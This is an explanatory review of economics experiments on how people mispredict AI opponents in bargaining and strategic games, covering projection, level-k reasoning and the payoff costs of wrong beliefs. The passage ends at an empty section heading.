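# Strategic mistakes people make when they misjudge AI opponents in games and bargaining

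## The games, and what counts as a mistake against an AI opponent

People who bargain, bid or play a game against an AI system have to guess what it will do, and they can guess wrong. They already face such systems in ordinary commerce. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers, and that a language model (an AI system trained on text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) takes part in the haggling on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Other algorithms set prices against human rivals or bid against human advertisers.

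Most of what researchers know about these mistakes comes from economics experiments in which volunteers play simple games for money against a computer. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 of these experiments, the earliest from the 1960s, and left open whether people overestimate or underestimate how rational artificial agents are. Few of the experiments were designed to answer that question, because experimenters mostly used computers to control what the other player did.

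### The games

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible. Human responders often refuse low offers, and many human proposers offer close to half.

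In the trust game, money also passes between two people, but neither can veto the transfer. The first player may send some of their money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. With tripling, the first player loses money by sending unless at least a third of the tripled amount comes back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A selfish player who meets the other side only once doesn't need to predict its move, since defecting is always best. In repeated games, cooperation is worthwhile against a counterpart that plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, so it matters a good deal whether the player recognises that strategy.

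In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If everyone else picks 50, the target is around 33. If everyone else expects that and picks 33, the target is around 22, and further steps of the same reasoning lead toward zero. A player's best choice depends on how many of these steps they expect the others to take, which is what level-k reasoning describes.

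In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidding the object's full value earns no profit, so bidders bid less, by an amount that depends on what they expect their rivals to bid. If they misjudge this, they can pay more than they needed to or lose an object they could have won at a profit.

Alternating-offer bargaining is closer to real haggling. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one, but delay eats into what there is to share. In the version that Fu and colleagues used, two players divide 100 points over at most three stages. Each stage of delay cuts the value of the first player's points to 60% of what it was, and the second player's to 40%. A purely selfish player can solve this from the end:

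- At stage three the first player makes the last offer and can claim practically all 100 points, by then worth 36 (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).
- At stage two the second player must therefore offer 60 points, worth 36 to the first player, and keeps 40, worth 16 (40 × 0.4).
- At stage one the first player offers 16, and the second has no reason to refuse.

The calculation works only if both sides care only about money and each expects the other to have done the same calculation. In the laboratory, almost nobody opened at 16.

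### Beliefs, best responses and payoff loss

Here *p* is what a player expects the AI to do, and *q* is what it actually does. Both can be probabilities. For a responder in the ultimatum game, *q* is the chance that it accepts each possible offer. The player's expected payoff from action *a* when the AI's behavior is *q* is *u*(*a*, *q*). The best response to a belief, *a*\*(*p*), is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, so each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do.

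The cost of a wrong belief, the payoff loss, is then

*L* = max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *q*) − *u*(*a*\*(*p*), *q*).

The first term is what the player could have earned with a correct belief about the other side, and the second is what they earn by acting on their actual belief.

In an ultimatum game over 10 units, with offers in whole units, a proposer who expects the AI to refuse anything below 4 offers 4 and keeps 6. If the AI would in fact accept 1, the proposer could have kept 9, so the mistake loses them 3 units. The opposite mistake is to offer 1, expecting the AI to accept it, when the AI refuses anything below 4. The proposer then gets nothing when they could have kept 6, a loss of 6 units.

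Underestimating the AI's demands leads to twice the loss here that overestimating them does, which gives an unsure proposer some reason for caution. An offer of 4 earns 6 whether or not the AI would have accepted 1. An offer of 1 earns 9 if the AI accepts it and nothing if it refuses, so it earns more on average only if the chance of acceptance is above two-thirds.

A third proposer knows that the AI accepts 1, but they offer 4 because a lopsided split seems unfair. This is not a mistake, because *u* has to include the value they put on fairness, and *L* is then zero. An experimenter who sees only the offers cannot tell this proposer from the one who misjudged the AI and lost 3.

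A player can also hold a badly wrong belief about an opponent without losing any money. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game for £3 against ChatGPT and Claude. Eleven students chose zero, and most of them said they expected the models to reason their way to zero or to cooperate by choosing it. Both models had picked 50. The average of 0, 50 and 50 is 33.3, and the target was two-thirds of that, 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so the students who had misjudged the models still won. Any guess below 50 would have won the full £3, a guess of exactly 50 would have tied all three players for £1 each, and a higher guess would have earned nothing.

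Zero is the Nash equilibrium of that game, and it happened to be among the best responses. The definition doesn't require this, because a mistake means doing worse than the best response to *q*, and distance from equilibrium is a poor guide to how much worse anyone did. Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, put bounds on what players in several experiments lost relative to the best they could have done against their opponents' true play. The average loss was between $0.03 and $0.64 per player, with stakes of $2 to $30. They also allowed for choices that were wrong given how opponents really played but right given what the player had been able to learn. *L* makes no such allowance and counts the loss from a wrong belief even when the player could not have known better.

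People also do not reliably choose the best response to their own beliefs. When Barak and Costa-Gomes showed their students every opponent's number in a nine-player contest, 59 of the 72 found the best reply. In a two-player contest against fellow students, only 17 chose a number that plausibly fitted their own stated predictions of what the others would do. A poor choice against an AI therefore may not come from a poor belief about it.

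### Why play changes when the other side is an AI

People do tend to play differently against computers. Across the experiments in March's review they acted more selfishly, and closer to what models of rational choice predict. Changed beliefs could produce that, but so could changed social preferences or a change in effort and attention, and only a belief can be a misjudgement of the AI. (It need not be one. Someone who expects a program to accept low offers may simply be right.)

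People with social preferences care about fairness or what others receive, as well as their own payoff. A program has no use for money, so a player may see no reason to be generous to it. The clearest evidence comes from public good games, in which each member of a group can keep their money or pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Contributions are typically around half as large when the other members are computers replaying choices that people made in an earlier session. March describes an experiment by Houser and Kurzban in which participants learned what the computers would contribute in each round before making their own choice, so wrong beliefs about the computers' contributions could not explain what participants chose. In another experiment, by Yamakawa and Okano, contributions rose when some participants received the computers' earnings, which also fits the explanation that players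 see less reason to be generous when only a program benefits.

People may think less hard or get less worked up when their opponent isn't a person. In an auction study that March also covers, Teubner and colleagues replayed the bids of earlier human bidders and told participants only that they faced computers. The participants bid less and showed less physical arousal, and their arousal was less closely tied to their bids. Lower arousal may explain the lower bids, but the participants didn't know how the computers bid, so they may also have expected weaker competition.

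Choices alone usually can't show which of these is at work, so the standard remedy is to ask players what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did this in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, using an ultimatum game between people, where a generous offer can come from a taste for equality or from fear of refusal. They asked 377 proposers from a representative Dutch panel how many people out of 100 would accept each of eight possible splits of €10, and compared the answers with what 335 responders had agreed to accept. On average, the proposers' estimates were substantially off. A model that used these inaccurate estimates predicted the proposers' offers better than one that assumed accurate beliefs.

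That experiment involved no AI, so it is a useful warning that people misjudge other people too. An error against an AI counts as an error *about AI* only to the extent that the same person would not have made it against a human. Testing this requires a comparison group with human opponents. Of the 90 studies in March's review, 54 compared play with and without computers.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated the effect of what people hear about an opponent from the effect of the opponent they meet. Their 1,395 participants competed in a live auction in which both bidders pay and only the higher one wins. Every description was true, but some named two possible opponents and some named none, so the same kind of opponent appeared under several descriptions. With the opponent held fixed, mentioning a possible human raised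 the typical price and mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it. Neither description changed how fast people responded to a rival's bid, which is some evidence against attention as the explanation. It is unclear whether the descriptions worked by changing beliefs, because Ferraz and Houf asked participants what they thought they had faced only after the last round.

### Who or what is on the other side

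The AI opponent or partner in an experiment can be several quite different things, and which one it is affects what we can conclude from the result about how people misjudge real AI.

The AI opponent has most often been a fixed program. Experimenters write a rule for it, such as an equilibrium strategy or a set of choices copied from earlier human players, so they know *q* and can calculate the payoff loss exactly. They have usually explained the rule to the participants as well. March counts 46 treatments with equilibrium programs, and in 37 of them participants had full information about the strategy, which forces *p* to equal *q*. Such designs are good for showing which errors remain when participants don't have to guess how the opponent will play. Akiyama and colleagues, for example, found that mispricing in an experimental asset market fell by half when a lone human trader knew that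 all the other traders were computers playing the equilibrium. But researchers can learn very little from these designs about what people expect from an AI that nobody has explained to them.

A learning algorithm adjusts its play, so *q* depends partly on the human's own earlier moves. Losses therefore have to be calculated over the whole course of play, since a move that lowers the human's payoff now may lead the algorithm to play in a way that raises it later. Participants in these experiments typically hear little about the algorithm, which is closer to real life, and the results show whether people can work out how it plays by watching. Their initial beliefs are harder to recover. Kasberger, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms, which keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The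 algorithms tended to cooperate less than people did, especially where cooperating was risky, and often used different strategies. Anyone who expected them to play like people would be wrong, but how many people expect this has to be measured separately.

Participants in experiments with language models arrive with beliefs formed by using them, and in that respect these experiments come closest to the question. But *q* depends on the model's version and its instructions. Barak and Costa-Gomes took one answer each from ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, and both models are long out of date. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 bargain live with students in March 2026. The model opened with an offer of 40 points out of 100 in 253 of 260 cases, which was less than the students, asked beforehand, had expected on average. The students did misjudge this model, but under a single prompt that they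 never saw, and their expectations might have been right under a different one.

Many commercial bargaining systems are delegates, meaning they act for a person or firm that receives what they earn. A delegate can run on any of the technologies above. Because someone loses when a delegate does badly, players' social preferences may matter again. Fu and colleagues tested this by keeping the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same prompt, and changing only whether the AI's earnings could count toward another participant's payment. If people play differently in the two conditions, it is hard to attribute the difference to a new belief about how the model plays. Outside the laboratory, social preferences and beliefs are harder to separate, since a player who meets a delegate may also wonder what its owner told it to do.

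Finally, an opponent labelled as an AI may be a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) ran a three-player bargaining game with 2,234 participants and labelled some of them to the others as AI agents or as AI delegates of humans. In groups with both human and AI labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Because people made every move and nobody knew their own label, the gap can only come from how players treated the label. Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not separate two possible explanations, that players expected an AI to settle for less or that they thought it deserved less. The experiment also cannot show that anyone was wrong about how AI behaves, because all the players were human.

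Players also do not always believe what they are told about their opponent. In that experiment, 9% said afterwards that they had doubted the AI players were AI. Doubt was much more common in Ferraz and Houf's auction, where 61% of the participants who were truthfully told that their opponent was human guessed at the end that they had been playing an AI.

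## Predicting an AI's choices from one's own and other people's

Someone who has never seen an AI counterpart play has to guess what it will do, and the easiest guess is roughly what a person would do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured how wrong that guess can be. They asked people to make a set of economic choices, then paid them to predict what a language model had chosen in the same situations.

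### The experiment

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants first made nine choices for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two were bets, and one asked how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. Four were dictator games, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, who cannot refuse. The other two were a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the two-thirds guessing game, both against other participants.

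The participants then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions on behalf of a busy human user, and read the instructions it had received. They predicted the chatbot's average answer to each question and earned 100 tokens (10 cents) for each prediction within 10% of it. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but the participants didn't know this.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted for GPT-4o | GPT-4o chose | *r* | *ρ* |
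|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100 (35% chance of getting back three times the bet) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.154 | 0.368 |
| Tokens bet out of 200 (50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.161 | 0.442 |
| Tokens in 60 days as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.145 | 0.459 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.204 | 0.347 |
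| Tokens given away out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Guessing game, number from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.078 | 0.401 |

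In every problem, the participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o gave away more than people did, accepted a far smaller reward for waiting, and hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Two kinds of projection

He and colleagues describe these beliefs with a formula:

predicted action = *ρ* · (own choice) + (1 − *ρ*) · (average human choice) + *r* · *b*

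Here *b* is the AI's actual choice minus the average human choice. A person with accurate beliefs has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1, so the formula gives the AI's actual choice.

People anticipate a share *r* of the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's. At *r* = 0, they expect the AI to choose just as the average person does. Anthropomorphic projection is expecting an AI to choose more like the average person than it does, which means that *r* is below 1. Self-projection, measured by *ρ*, is expecting an AI to choose as one would choose oneself. If *ρ* is 0.4 and one person gives away 10 tokens more than another, the first person's prediction of how much the AI will give is 4 tokens higher than the second's.

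Self-projection makes generous people predict too much generosity and stingy people too little. These errors cancel out across the whole group, so *ρ* has no effect on the mean prediction. The researchers could therefore estimate *r* from the group averages and *ρ* from the differences between individuals.

With *X* for the average human choice, *P* for the average prediction and *Y* for the AI's average choice, the estimate of *r* is

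*r* = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

In the prisoner's dilemma, 57.3% of people cooperated. They predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51.2% of the time, but it cooperated 10.1% of the time. The prediction was 41.1 points from GPT-4o's rate and the human rate was 47.2 points from it, so *r* = 1 − 41.1/47.2 = 0.13. This means people anticipated about an eighth of the difference between their own rate and GPT-4o's. They did worse in the guessing game, where their own guesses averaged 50.7 and they expected 48.6 from GPT-4o, which guessed 24.1, so *r* was 0.08. Across the nine problems, *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

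The formula is flawed because it uses distances and ignores direction. On the first bet, people staked 32 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would stake 36, but it staked 12. They expected GPT-4o to stake more than they did, when it actually staked less, yet the formula still gives an *r* of 0.15. If the calculation kept the signs, *r* would be −0.22. This strengthens the case for a misperception, but it also means it is wrong to say that people anticipated part of the difference on that bet.

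He and colleagues estimated *ρ* as the slope from a regression of participants' predictions on their own choices. The slope was positive in every problem, ranging from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the dictator game with doubled gifts. The prisoner's dilemma slope looks small partly because participants could only cooperate or defect. Those who cooperated predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate roughly 58% of the time, about 15 percentage points more than the 43% predicted by those who defected.

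To check whether participants were just repeating numbers they remembered from the first part, the researchers included a 200-token dictator game that appeared only among the predictions. People who had given more in the other dictator games predicted more generosity from GPT-4o in this one, while their choices on the bets explained little of their predictions. So participants seem to have attributed their own generosity to the AI rather than just repeating earlier answers.

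### Predicting other people instead

He and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2025 with 300 new participants to see whether people misjudge other humans in the same way. This time, participants predicted the average choices of other participants instead of GPT-4o's.

Self-projection was about as strong as before, with slopes from 0.22 to 0.59. On average, the slope for GPT-4o was 0.87 times the slope for people. Going by one's own choice is therefore a general habit, and people don't do it more when predicting an AI. A person with no better information can sensibly treat their own choice as one clue to what other people do, and may suppose that a model trained on human writing chooses similarly.

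The average predictions, however, were far more accurate for people than for GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new participants predicted 56.3% cooperation and the true rate was 55.3%. In the guessing game, they predicted 48.5 and the true average was 49.3. The first group had predicted almost the same number for GPT-4o, 48.6, which was about twice GPT-4o's true average. The two groups took part eight months apart and differed in average age (37 and 44), so He and colleagues don't make much of the comparison. Still, the age difference seems unlikely to explain an error of 24 points in one group and less than one in the other.

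One might expect regular users of AI to know better, but the experiment gives no evidence that they do. Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week were no more accurate about GPT-4o than the rest, and neither were those who paid for a subscription. People who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude showed slightly more self-projection than people who hadn't. Participants whom the software caught copying text from the page did predict better, possibly because some of them put the questions to a chatbot. Ordinary use may just be the wrong kind of experience, since someone who asks a chatbot to write emails never finds out how it would split 100 tokens with a stranger. (Why wrong beliefs can survive even relevant experience is a later subject.)

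Predicting what an AI will do is also different from judging what it should do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain how socially appropriate it was to split £10 in each of eleven ways. Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The second group rated the splits as less appropriate overall, though the most common response was the same. Such ratings may well affect how people treat an AI's offer, but holding a model to a stricter standard doesn't mean being wrong about how it behaves.

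### Earlier work on what AI can do

Before this experiment, researchers had mostly studied beliefs about ability, using questions with a correct answer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 school mathematics problems to ask whether people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and people got 67%, and the problems that people found hard were not the ones ChatGPT tended to fail.

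Participants who earned money for predicting ChatGPT's answers expected it to struggle with the problems people find hard. As problems got harder for people, participants' confidence fell about half as steeply as when they predicted a person's answers. They also took failures on easy problems as a worse sign than failures on hard ones, which is a sound inference about a schoolchild but was no use for judging ChatGPT.

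In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or the AI and saw whether their pick succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does, 34% of participants were giving it every problem by the end. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Because the researchers changed only the presentation, the difference is good evidence that a human-like appearance itself encourages people to reason about an AI as if it were human. The study by He and colleagues did not vary how its chatbot appeared, so its results can't show that.

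The same habit can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were mistakes that a reasonable person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others missed the subject. Parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. Yet 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

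Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 judgements of a similar kind. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had done on another, and revised their estimate. The researchers used these judgements to build a statistical model of how people generalise, then worked out how well people's expectations would match the real performance of eight language models. GPT-4 did best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who want to be 99% sure, because people who saw it succeed became too confident about other questions. The differences at the 99% level were small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from zero to one.

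He and colleagues cite this research as showing that people generalise well about other people and badly about language models. Vafa and colleagues did find that, but in a small side experiment with only two kinds of question, chemistry and logical deduction, and they call for a broader test. A year earlier, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

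None of this shows what people expect in a game, because a player can be right about how clever an AI counterpart is and still have no idea whether it will cooperate.

### What a false prediction costs in a game

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the largest error about strategic play was overestimating GPT-4o's rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by 41 percentage points. This error would not have lowered a selfish player's payoff. Both players got 80 tokens if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 60 and the defector 90. Defecting therefore earned 10 tokens more whatever the other side did. A player who expected GPT-4o to cooperate 51% of the time would expect about 80 tokens from defecting and 70 from cooperating. At the true rate of 10%, the figures are about 72 and 62, so a selfish player would defect either way.

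The same belief can mislead a player who likes to cooperate with cooperators. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth an extra 50 tokens to the player, on top of the money. Cooperating is then better than defecting by 50*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance that the other side cooperates. At the believed 51%, this is a gain of about 16 tokens, so the player cooperates. At the true 10%, it is a loss of 5. The false belief leads to a mistake here only because the player has social preferences.

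The guessing game is less forgiving. He and colleagues had their participants play it against one another, so again nobody lost money by misjudging GPT-4o. But imagine one of them in the three-player game that Barak and Costa-Gomes used, against two AI opponents that each pick 24. Any guess below 24 wins, and any guess above it loses. A player who expects both opponents to pick about 48 might choose two-thirds of that, 32, and would lose the whole prize. (Some students in the real game made the opposite error and expected too much reasoning from the models.)

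### Letting the AI choose

He and colleagues also modeled how projection affects people who can delegate a decision to an AI. In their model, the right action depends on facts that the user doesn't know. The user can act on what is usually right, spend time and attention finding out the facts, or delegate to the AI, which takes neither. The user's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one, plus a penalty for any time and attention spent.

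In the model, a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a user wants to give the right amount to a charity, and that amount varies around a usual figure with a standard deviation of $10. If the user gives the usual figure without looking into the charity, the average loss is 10² = 100. Suppose also that the user's *r* is 0.2, about the highest value in the experiment.

- The first AI always gives $51 too much. The user expects it to be off by only 0.2 × 51 = $10.20, for a loss of 104. That is worse than 100, so the user doesn't delegate and never loses more than 100.
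- An improved AI gives $49 too much. The user now expects it to be off by $9.80, for a loss of 96, and delegates whenever research would cost more than that. The true loss is 49² = 2,401.

A user with accurate beliefs would delegate to neither AI, so the improvement would not affect them. The biased user is worse off because the slight improvement persuades them to delegate to an AI that is still far too inaccurate. In this example, they remain worse off while the AI's error is between $10 and $50. Below $10, delegating is better than giving the usual amount blindly.

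Self-projection can leave a user with more unusual taste better off than one closer to the average, because the first can tell that the AI doesn't suit them. Suppose the AI always does exactly what suits the average user, and *ρ* is 0.4. A user whose ideal donation is $16 above average thinks the AI will partly share this taste, and expects it to miss by 0.6 × 16 = $9.60. The expected loss is 92, so this user delegates when research costs more than 92, and actually loses 256. A user whose ideal donation is $17 above average expects a miss of $10.20 and a loss of 104, so this user decides against delegating and never loses more than 100.

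These are theoretical results, and nobody in the experiment delegated anything. In the model, the user also makes only one decision and has no chance to learn. A real donor who noticed that an AI had given $49 too much would presumably not use it again.

### Other models and other games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the estimates of *r* do not carry over well to other AI systems. He and colleagues put the same questions to three other models of the time. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro never. The participants, who did not know which model they were predicting, had predicted 51% cooperation, which was almost exactly right for Gemini 1.5 Flash and much too low for GPT-4o-mini.

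Two of the errors are better supported, because the average prediction was too high for all four models. The models guessed between 22 and 34 in the guessing game, compared with an average prediction of 48.6. They asked for between 150 and 224 tokens to wait the extra month, and the average prediction was 282.

GPT-4o also had to reply with only a number or a letter, without reasoning first. In real negotiations, people usually face a model that can write at length or think before it answers, and it may choose differently. The results also depend on the game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in a trust game, an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Someone who expected it to play like a person in those games would have made the opposite mistake, expecting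 too little cooperation.

More recent comparisons show the same spread. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. So there is no typical AI choice that people could learn and rely on. To predict well, they need to know at least the model, its instructions and the game.

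The estimates of *ρ* should remain valid for longer as AI models change. People differ in what they would do, so if they base their predictions on their own choices, those predictions will differ whatever the AI does. For this reason, He and colleagues regard self-projection as their main discovery. They accept that newer models may come closer to people's average expectations.

GPT-4o knew nothing about its users, and it is less clear what happens when an AI does. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help build agents to represent them in home energy decisions. He used a system running GPT-5 to draft a description of each person from a survey, and each participant then corrected and tested theirs in an interview. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well. When people and agents separately answered questions about the same five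 scenarios, the match was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the people's. Twelve people are too few to estimate anything like *ρ*, but the result suggests that giving an AI personal information can make people more confident that it will choose as they would without ensuring that it does.

The biggest gap is that participants in the main experiment predicted an AI's choices without playing against it. The task was still realistic in one way, because GPT-4o was choosing for a human user, and anyone who bargains with another person's delegate has to make that kind of prediction. But people often don't act on their stated beliefs, as Barak and Costa-Gomes found with their students, so a wrong prediction may not lead to a wrong move. The students in Fu and colleagues' study did bargain with the model whose offers they had predicted, and they expected it to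 be more generous than it was. In the dictator games, by contrast, GPT-4o had been more generous than people predicted.

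## How many steps of reasoning people expect from an AI

In the guessing game, someone who thinks an AI reasons further than a person should pick a lower number against it. Experimental results are mixed on whether people do this. Some students in a British laboratory switched to zero when chatbots replaced their human opponents. But in a study by He and colleagues, Americans who predicted GPT-4o's choices expected it to guess about the same number as a person, and about 200 entrants in a Russian tournament played much the same way against language models as against one another.

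### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who picks a number at random without thinking about the others. Level-0 players therefore average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. In a large group, where a player's own number hardly moves the average, a level-*k* player picks

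50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is about 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2, 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4. Further steps bring the number closer to zero, the Nash equilibrium.

In a group of three, a player's own number counts for a third of the average, so each step of reasoning lowers the guess by more. A player who expects the other two to average *m* hits the target exactly by solving *x* = (2/3)(*x* + 2*m*)/3, which gives *x* = 4*m*/7. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 29 rather than 33 (two-thirds of 50).

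A level-k player oddly assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. Camerer, Ho and Chong relaxed this assumption in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be spread over all the lower levels. If a level-2 player in a large group thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, they expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40. They pick two-thirds of that, 26.7, rather than the 22.2 they would pick in the level-k model. Zero is rarely a good choice on this view. If even a tenth of a large group picks at random and everyone else picks zero, the average is 5 and the target is 3.3.

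Real players stop after a few steps of reasoning. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) note that in Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, nobody chose zero and only 6% chose a number below 10. Students averaged 36.7 in her games where the target was two-thirds of the average.

### What a player's number reveals

A player who picks 33 may be unable to think a second step ahead, or may be able to reason all the way to zero but expect everyone else to pick around 50. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) changed what players believed about their opponents' sophistication and found that the players' numbers depended heavily on it. For example, players chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. The level of reasoning someone shows in a game can therefore be lower than the level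 they are capable of.

Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model that separates ability from expectation. In the model, a player takes another step of reasoning only if the likely gain is worth the mental effort, so the number of steps they can manage depends on their ability and on the stakes. How many of those steps they use depends on the opponent, because there is no point in going more than one step further than the opponent will. Roughly,

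level shown = the smaller of (own limit) and (level expected of the opponent + 1).

It is hard to tell from the numbers people pick what they believe about an AI, because someone who can manage only two steps picks 22 whether they expect a chatbot to stop after one step or to reason all the way to zero. So a person whose number stays the same when an AI replaces a human opponent may still think the AI is cleverer. A lower number against the AI is better evidence that they think so, as long as the player hasn't had more practice by then.

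Some people may not adjust to their opponents. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehr and Huck in which players below a certain level of cognitive ability ignored how sophisticated their opponents were. They also cite one by Eichberger and colleagues in which 72% of participants preferred playing a game theorist to playing a "granny", and the same share thought the theorist's moves were easier to predict. If people see AI systems as similar to game theorists, they may feel confident that an AI will play the textbook solution, whether or not it does.

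### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

Barak and Costa-Gomes had their 72 students play six versions of the guessing game against one another, including a three-player version for £3. The students then predicted one another's numbers in some of these versions before playing the three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude.

The students chose 29 on average against fellow students and 23 against the models. Half chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, and a little over a third chose higher numbers, by 7 points. Three students (4.2%) chose zero against fellow students, and eleven (15.3%) did so against the models. These eleven account for much of the difference between the averages, which are 30.5 and 27.2 without the zeros.

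After choosing, the students wrote down their reasons. Six of the eleven said that the models could reason their way to zero or would already know similar games. Four expected cooperation because players who all pick the same number share the prize. The remaining student expected the two models to cooperate at least with each other. Cooperation is a strange thing to expect in this game, because the group wins £3 in total however many players share the prize.

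In this game, believing that the AI is rational and believing that it is cooperative both lead players to choose zero. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two beliefs would lead to opposite predictions, since a selfish and rational AI would defect and a cooperative one wouldn't. Describing these students simply as expecting more rationality from AI would therefore be a mistake.

The order of play weakens the main result. Every student played against other students first and the models later, and people tend to choose lower numbers as they repeat the game, even when nobody tells them how they did. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against students was also the first game played, so practice could have made the most difference there. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the gap between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4.1, and a gap of that size could easily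 be due to chance (*p* = 0.153). The number of students who chose zero still rose, from three of 54 against other students to nine against the models (*p* = 0.066).

Leaving out a quarter of the students also makes a real difference harder to detect, so this check doesn't show that practice explains the result. But even in the other three sessions, students spent time between the two games predicting what their fellow students would choose, and that exercise might lead anyone to think a step further. Barak and Costa-Gomes could have ruled this out by having half the students face the models first.

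They attribute the shift mostly to students with high strategic ability, and here their numbers don't add up. To qualify, a student had to do three things:

- choose zero in at least one two-player game, where the lower number always wins and zero can't lose
- find the best reply when they could see everyone else's numbers
- choose consistently with their own predictions of what others would do.

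Twelve students met all three conditions. However, the statistical test compares 17 students with the other 55, and 17 is the number who met the last condition, regardless of the other two. In the same test, the share of able students choosing zero against the models is given as 35.7%, which no whole number of students out of 12 or 17 would produce. Elsewhere, Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute four of the eleven zeros to the able group. If that is right and the group has twelve members, a third of them chose zero, compared with 12% of everyone else. That fits their account, but most of the gap would disappear if two of those four students had chosen differently.

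### What it costs to expect zero

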